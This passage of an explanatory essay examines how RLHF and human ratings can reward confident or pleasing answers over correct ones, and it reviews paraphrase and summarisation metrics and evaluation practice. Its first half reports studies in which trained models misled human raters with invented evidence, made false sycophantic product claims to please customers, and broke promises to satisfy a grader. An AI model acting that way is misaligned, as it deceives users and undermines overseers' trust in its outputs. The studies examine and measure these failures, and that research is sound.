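| Professional knowledge | 42.4 | 46.4 | 88.9 | 89.4 |

Confidence rose on every test, but accuracy rose by more on all except TruthfulQA. This goes against the claim that preference training generally raises confidence faster than correctness. The comparison is slightly biased against that claim, because a model that starts out 98.5% confident has little room to become more confident. The TruthfulQA exception also complicates the result, because its questions invite plausible false answers.

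Leng and colleagues could reduce the overconfidence by changing the reward. One of their methods removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r̂, and then uses

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

as the reward, where Δ is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, calibration error fell from 17.3% under ordinary RLHF to 4.6%, with slightly higher accuracy. The method still depends on the reward model to recognise good answers, so it can't correct for errors that the reward model doesn't detect.

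### When raters can't check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models became more convincing without becoming more correct. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. When the reward for the story task came from a model of general human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. After training, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

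Tone was at most part of the reason. The trained model supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

The story experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input didn't include the stories at all. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy in the general-preference setting rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so people might still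 find the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

The correction makes the original result less alarming but more informative. The model learned to answer correctly when it had the information and the reward model could check its answers, and to argue well otherwise. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the full text too. The people who gave overall scores in Hosking's study were in a similar position, since only the error-checkers were told to look facts up.

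Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a larger drop in truthfulness in a simulated shop. A language model knew that a product had the feature a customer wanted, knew that the feature was missing, or had no information about it. When Llama 3 8B had no information, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When it knew the feature was missing, that claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases. Averaged over the three equally common situations, the share of answers that matched the model's information fell from 71% to 44%.

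Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The model apparently still had much of the relevant information but had stopped reporting it. Its false claims were what the customer hoped to hear, so the result is closer to sycophancy than to ordinary overconfidence. The result supports the worry that training for approval can reduce correctness, but a shop that rewards immediate satisfaction creates an unusually strong incentive to make false claims, and the study didn't measure how assertive the answers sounded.

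### Incentives without human raters

Training can also teach a model to please a grader when no person rates the answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what an automated grader rewarded, then tested whether the copies would break a promise in order to complete a task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This supports the premise that training makes models pursue high scores, but the experiment did not examine human raters or a confident tone.

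In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how overconfidence can arise even when answers are graded correctly. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so a model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so training on human ratings can improve correctness in some areas.

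## How to evaluate generated text with more than one score

Hosking still regards human evaluation as the best way to measure a model, although his own study showed that tone misleads annotators. One chapter of his thesis calls it "the gold standard", contradicting the title of his 2024 paper. He asks annotators to compare two outputs on one quality at a time, first for fluency, for example, and then for closeness in meaning to the original. He separates the qualities because they often conflict, and the right balance between them depends on what the text is for.

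### Paraphrases: same meaning, different words

A paraphrase should keep a sentence's meaning and change its wording. A program can keep the meaning perfectly by copying its input, which Hosking calls "useless in practice".

BLEU, a common automatic score, doesn't penalize copying. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in an output also appear in human-written reference texts. On Paralex, a dataset of questions, exact copies of the input score 37.1, slightly more than the 36.3 of Separator, Hosking's first paraphrasing model. His main metric is therefore iBLEU, which subtracts a penalty for overlap with the input:

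iBLEU = α · BLEU(output, references) − (1 − α) · BLEU(output, input)

With α set to 0.8, copying the input scores 0.8 × 37.1 − 0.2 × 100 = 9.7. Separator has an overlap of 35.4 with the input and scores 22.0.

But iBLEU still depends on the references. Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model that Hosking had not trained on these datasets, scored 7.9, which is worse than copying. On a separate automatic test of whether the input and output imply each other, Mistral scored 88.1 and Separator scored 60.8. Mistral's paraphrases kept the meaning well but seldom used the same words as the references.

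Separator encodes a sentence's meaning and form separately. It is trained to reproduce a target question from two other questions, one with the same meaning and one with the same form. For the target "How heavy is a moose?", these might be "What is the weight of an average moose?" and "How much is a surgeon's income?" Only the first is about a moose and only the second has the target's sentence pattern, so the model learns to take meaning from the first and form from the second.

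To write a paraphrase, Separator keeps the meaning encoding and changes the form encoding. It represents form with four codes, each chosen from 256 options, so finding a new form is a simple classification problem. Hosking checked the separation by using each encoding to look up the most similar question. The meaning encoding found a question with the same meaning 94.4% of the time and one with the same sentence pattern 5.3% of the time. For the form encoding, the figures were 6.5% and 86.6%.

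Hosking's next model, Calypso, arranges the form codes in a hierarchy, so it can set a general sentence pattern before the details. Given "What are the best ways to defrost lobster tails?", Calypso generated "How do you thaw frozen lobster tails?" while Separator generated a question about defrosting chicken.

Crowdworkers then compared paraphrases of 300 sentences from three datasets. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. The VAE is a simpler model whose paraphrases tend to stay close to the input. Latent BoW is an earlier system that plans a paraphrase as an unordered set of words.

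| System | Meaning | Different wording | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | +27 | −29 | +15 |
| Latent BoW | −18 | +9 | −24 |
| Separator | −25 | +24 | −9 |
| Calypso | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | +19 | −2 | +18 |

With separate scores, a developer who has to pick one system must still decide how much each quality matters. A simple average of the three columns puts the VAE ahead of Calypso, although the VAE changes the wording least. Calypso comes out ahead only when different wording gets more than about 42% of the weight, with the rest split equally between meaning and fluency. That weighting might suit someone who wants varied questions for training a question-answering system, but not someone rewording a safety notice. Asking for one overall preference leaves this decision to each annotator, and the developer never learns what weights they used.

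### Turning reviews into paths

Hosking's other main task was summarising customer reviews of hotels and products. A good summary reports what many reviewers think. It should also help the reader choose between hotels, but the most common opinions are often the same for every hotel. Hosking also wants summaries to be *attributable*, meaning a reader can trace each statement to the review sentences that support it.

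His summarisers, Hercules and HIRO, group similar sentences using *hierarchical residual quantisation*. An encoder first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, the vector z. The first level of the hierarchy has 12 vectors of its own, and the model picks the one closest to z and subtracts it. The second level has another 12, from which the model picks the closest to what is left over. This continues for 12 levels. At level d, the model picks the code q that minimises

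‖z − (C₁(q₁) + … + C_{d−1}(q_{d−1})) − C_d(q)‖²

where Cᵢ(qᵢ) is the vector picked at level i. The sequence of codes is the sentence's path.

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, z is (5.2, 2.9) and the first level offers (5, 2) and (−4, 1). The model picks (5, 2), which leaves (0.2, 0.9). If the second level offers (1, 0) and (0, 1), it picks (0, 1), which leaves (0.2, −0.1). The path is "first option, second option", and the two chosen vectors add up to (5, 3), close to z.

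Early codes should capture the topic and later ones the details, but subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this. Hosking therefore starts the deeper levels with smaller vectors and randomly cuts paths short during training, so that the early codes have to be useful by themselves. For HIRO, he also trains the encoder to give similar paths to sentences that share vocabulary when one implies the other. "Dessert was delicious!" and "The steak is very good" can then share the start of a path.

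HIRO stores every sentence as a path, so it can find common opinions by counting. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2024) describes how it looks for paths, or beginnings of paths, that are unusually common in one hotel's reviews. It divides the share of that hotel's reviews containing the path by the average share across all hotels, with a smoothing constant that dampens extreme ratios. Without the smoothing, a complaint about thin walls in 40% of one hotel's reviews and 5% of reviews elsewhere would score 8, while praise for the staff in 60% of its reviews and 50% elsewhere would score 1.2. HIRO then gives the sentences from the highest-scoring paths to a language model to summarise.

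Hercules, the earlier system, writes a sentence directly from each path it selects. The review sentences on that path serve as the evidence. HIRO comes in three versions that differ in how precisely a reader can trace a statement:

- The first quotes one representative review sentence from each group.
- The second has a language model write one sentence per group, so the reader can look up the group behind it.
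- The third has the language model write the whole summary at once, which reads better but no longer shows which group supports which statement.

A traceable statement can still be wrong. In an automatic check, 81.6% of the sentences from HIRO's second version and 85.4% of those from Hercules had support from at least one sentence in their group. The groups can also mix topics. One group for a hotel in Key West combined comments about the pool with comments about the staff, and HIRO's output praised both in one sentence. But a reader who doubts a statement can check it against a short list of sentences instead of hundreds of reviews.

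### A stock sentence that beats human summaries

A summary of hotel reviews can score well on *prevalence*, an existing metric, without helping the reader choose a hotel. For each sentence in a summary, a model estimates what share of the reviews support it, and the metric averages those shares. When Hosking used "The rooms are clean and comfortable" as the summary for every hotel in the dataset, it scored 72%, while the human-written summaries scored 44%. The sentence scored well because many reviewers say something similar.

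His corrected metric, specificity-adjusted prevalence, subtracts a penalty for sentences that would fit other hotels:

SAP = prevalence − α · genericness

Genericness is the average share of other hotels' summaries that support each sentence. Hosking sets α to 0.5, so HIRO's whole-summary version, with a prevalence of 44.0% and a genericness of 28.8%, scores 29.6. The human-written summaries score 19.2 because their genericness is 50.2%.

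The thesis doesn't give a corrected score for the stock sentence, but it's easy to estimate. If every hotel has the same summary, genericness should be 100%, which gives a score of 72 − 50 = 22. This is below HIRO but above the human-written summaries. The stock sentence would score below the human summaries only if α were more than about 0.56. Hosking says he chose α = 0.5 arbitrarily and that the systems he tested ranked much the same for values between 0.3 and 0.7. The stock sentence was not one of those systems, and its position relative to the human summaries does change within that range.

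Hosking assumed that his metric would also have flaws, so he had people judge the summaries too. Annotators read 50 reviews, compared two summaries for accuracy, detail and coherence, and gave an overall preference. The study included 900 comparisons across ten hotels and ten products. The scores are again wins minus losses, in percentage points. SemAE is an earlier system that builds summaries out of review sentences.

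| Summary | Accuracy | Detail | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, whole-summary version | +57 | +50 | +42 | +64 |
| Mistral 7B alone | +35 | +12 | +32 | +39 |
| Human-written | +2 | +14 | +21 | +15 |
| One random review | −24 | +2 | −20 | −25 |
| SemAE | −31 | −37 | −27 | −43 |
| Hercules | −39 | −42 | −49 | −51 |

HIRO's lead over Mistral was statistically significant on everything except coherence. HIRO used Mistral 7B to write its summaries, so the difference comes from the material that Mistral received. Part of the difference may be quantity, because Mistral alone read only eight randomly chosen reviews, while HIRO selected sentences from all of them. The choice of sentences also seems to matter. When Hosking gave Mistral groups of hotel-review sentences found by a standard clustering method, the corrected metric was 22.0, compared with 29.6 for HIRO's groups.

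The random review scored about average for detail and badly for accuracy, so annotators didn't base all four scores on one general impression. In most of the other rows, though, the scores rise and fall together, and it is hard to judge the balance of opinion in 50 reviews after skimming them. Annotators may have rated a well-written summary as more accurate than it was.

A smaller study compared the three versions of HIRO. The version that writes one sentence per group scored +65 for detail and −41 for coherence, while the whole-summary version scored +19 for detail and +63 for coherence. Annotators preferred the whole-summary version overall, by +67 to −16. A developer who saw only the overall score would not learn that the sentence-per-group version was more detailed. That version also lets readers trace its statements, but annotators weren't asked about this.

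### Better annotators and more direct tests

Hosking's general advice about human feedback is less specific than these experiments. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues recommend either using a selected pool of annotators with training and incentives, or carefully combining several annotators' judgements. In his article for Prolific, he adds fair pay, precise definitions and a diverse group of annotators. Prolific supplied the annotators for his study, so it has a commercial interest in some of this advice.

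Training annotators should help prevent some of the mistakes they made in the study, such as marking a true but irrelevant answer as false. Their pay also matters, because checking a fact takes much longer than forming an impression.

The paper cites *jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, as an example of careful aggregation. The developer trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge an item, and decides who should sit on a jury, for instance how many members should come from a group that a comment insults. The model fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them. This lets the developer choose how much say each group gets, whereas an ordinary majority vote gives the most say to whichever group supplies the most annotators.

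Using several annotators works best for questions people reasonably disagree on, such as whether a comment is offensive. It helps less with factual errors that most annotators miss, because a majority vote misses those even more often than a single annotator does. Having one annotator look up a statement is more useful for catching these errors than having ten judge it without checking.

The same problem affects Hosking's separate questions, since tone swayed people even when they were asked specifically about factual errors. But separate questions make the bias easier to find. Hosking and his co-authors could compare the crowd's error counts with their own because both groups had answered the same narrow question, whereas a gap between two overall ratings could have come from a difference in taste.

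Hosking doubts that better annotation can remove every bias. He writes that assertiveness is one confounder, but there are probably others, and "it seems an impossible task to try to find them all". He therefore also suggests measuring usefulness more directly. In his view, human feedback captures how pleasing an answer is, and developers should find out whether the answer helps.

For the question about boiling an egg, that would mean asking whether the yolk came out soft. For paraphrases, it could mean testing whether a question-answering system improves when trained on them. These tests are slower and more expensive than ratings, and some outcomes may take years to appear, such as whether medical or financial advice was good. Each use also needs its own test design, whereas an overall rating works for any request.

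A model can game direct measures too. The 2019 question generator produced "who in anglicans ?", which was useful enough to the program that scored it. A test of usefulness needs to involve the people the text is for, or a substitute that fails in the same ways they do.

### What developers do now

Cohere's 2025 report on Command A describes a mixture of these approaches. For mathematics and code, the company used verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer or running a program instead of asking for an opinion. Its human evaluators had special training and didn't know which model had written which answer, so a model's name couldn't influence them, though its tone still could. In the last stage of training, Cohere kept polishing the model until human preference stopped rising, so an overall preference still determined when the model was finished. Hosking is one of the report's many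 authors, but this doesn't show that he designed the evaluation.

Other developers have moved towards rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request. The ten error types in the 2024 paper work like a rubric that applies to every request, but they can't cover what a specific answer should contain. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points, based on the physicians' judgement, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Anyone who disagrees with the points can inspect and change them.

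Rubrics can also supply the reward in training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues generated a checklist for each instruction, scored answers against it with a language model and small checking programs, and trained on the combined score. This was the only method they tested that improved results on all five benchmarks. But a model that judges whether an answer is "accurate" may be swayed by confident wording, as reward models are. A rubric therefore helps most when its items are concrete enough to check.

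The comparison site LMArena keeps the overall preference and tries to correct it afterwards. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings to estimate how much those features contribute to a language model's success. This can overcorrect, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. It also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. In 2025 LMArena experimented with adding emojis and positive or negative sentiment, but an answer can sound completely certain without either.
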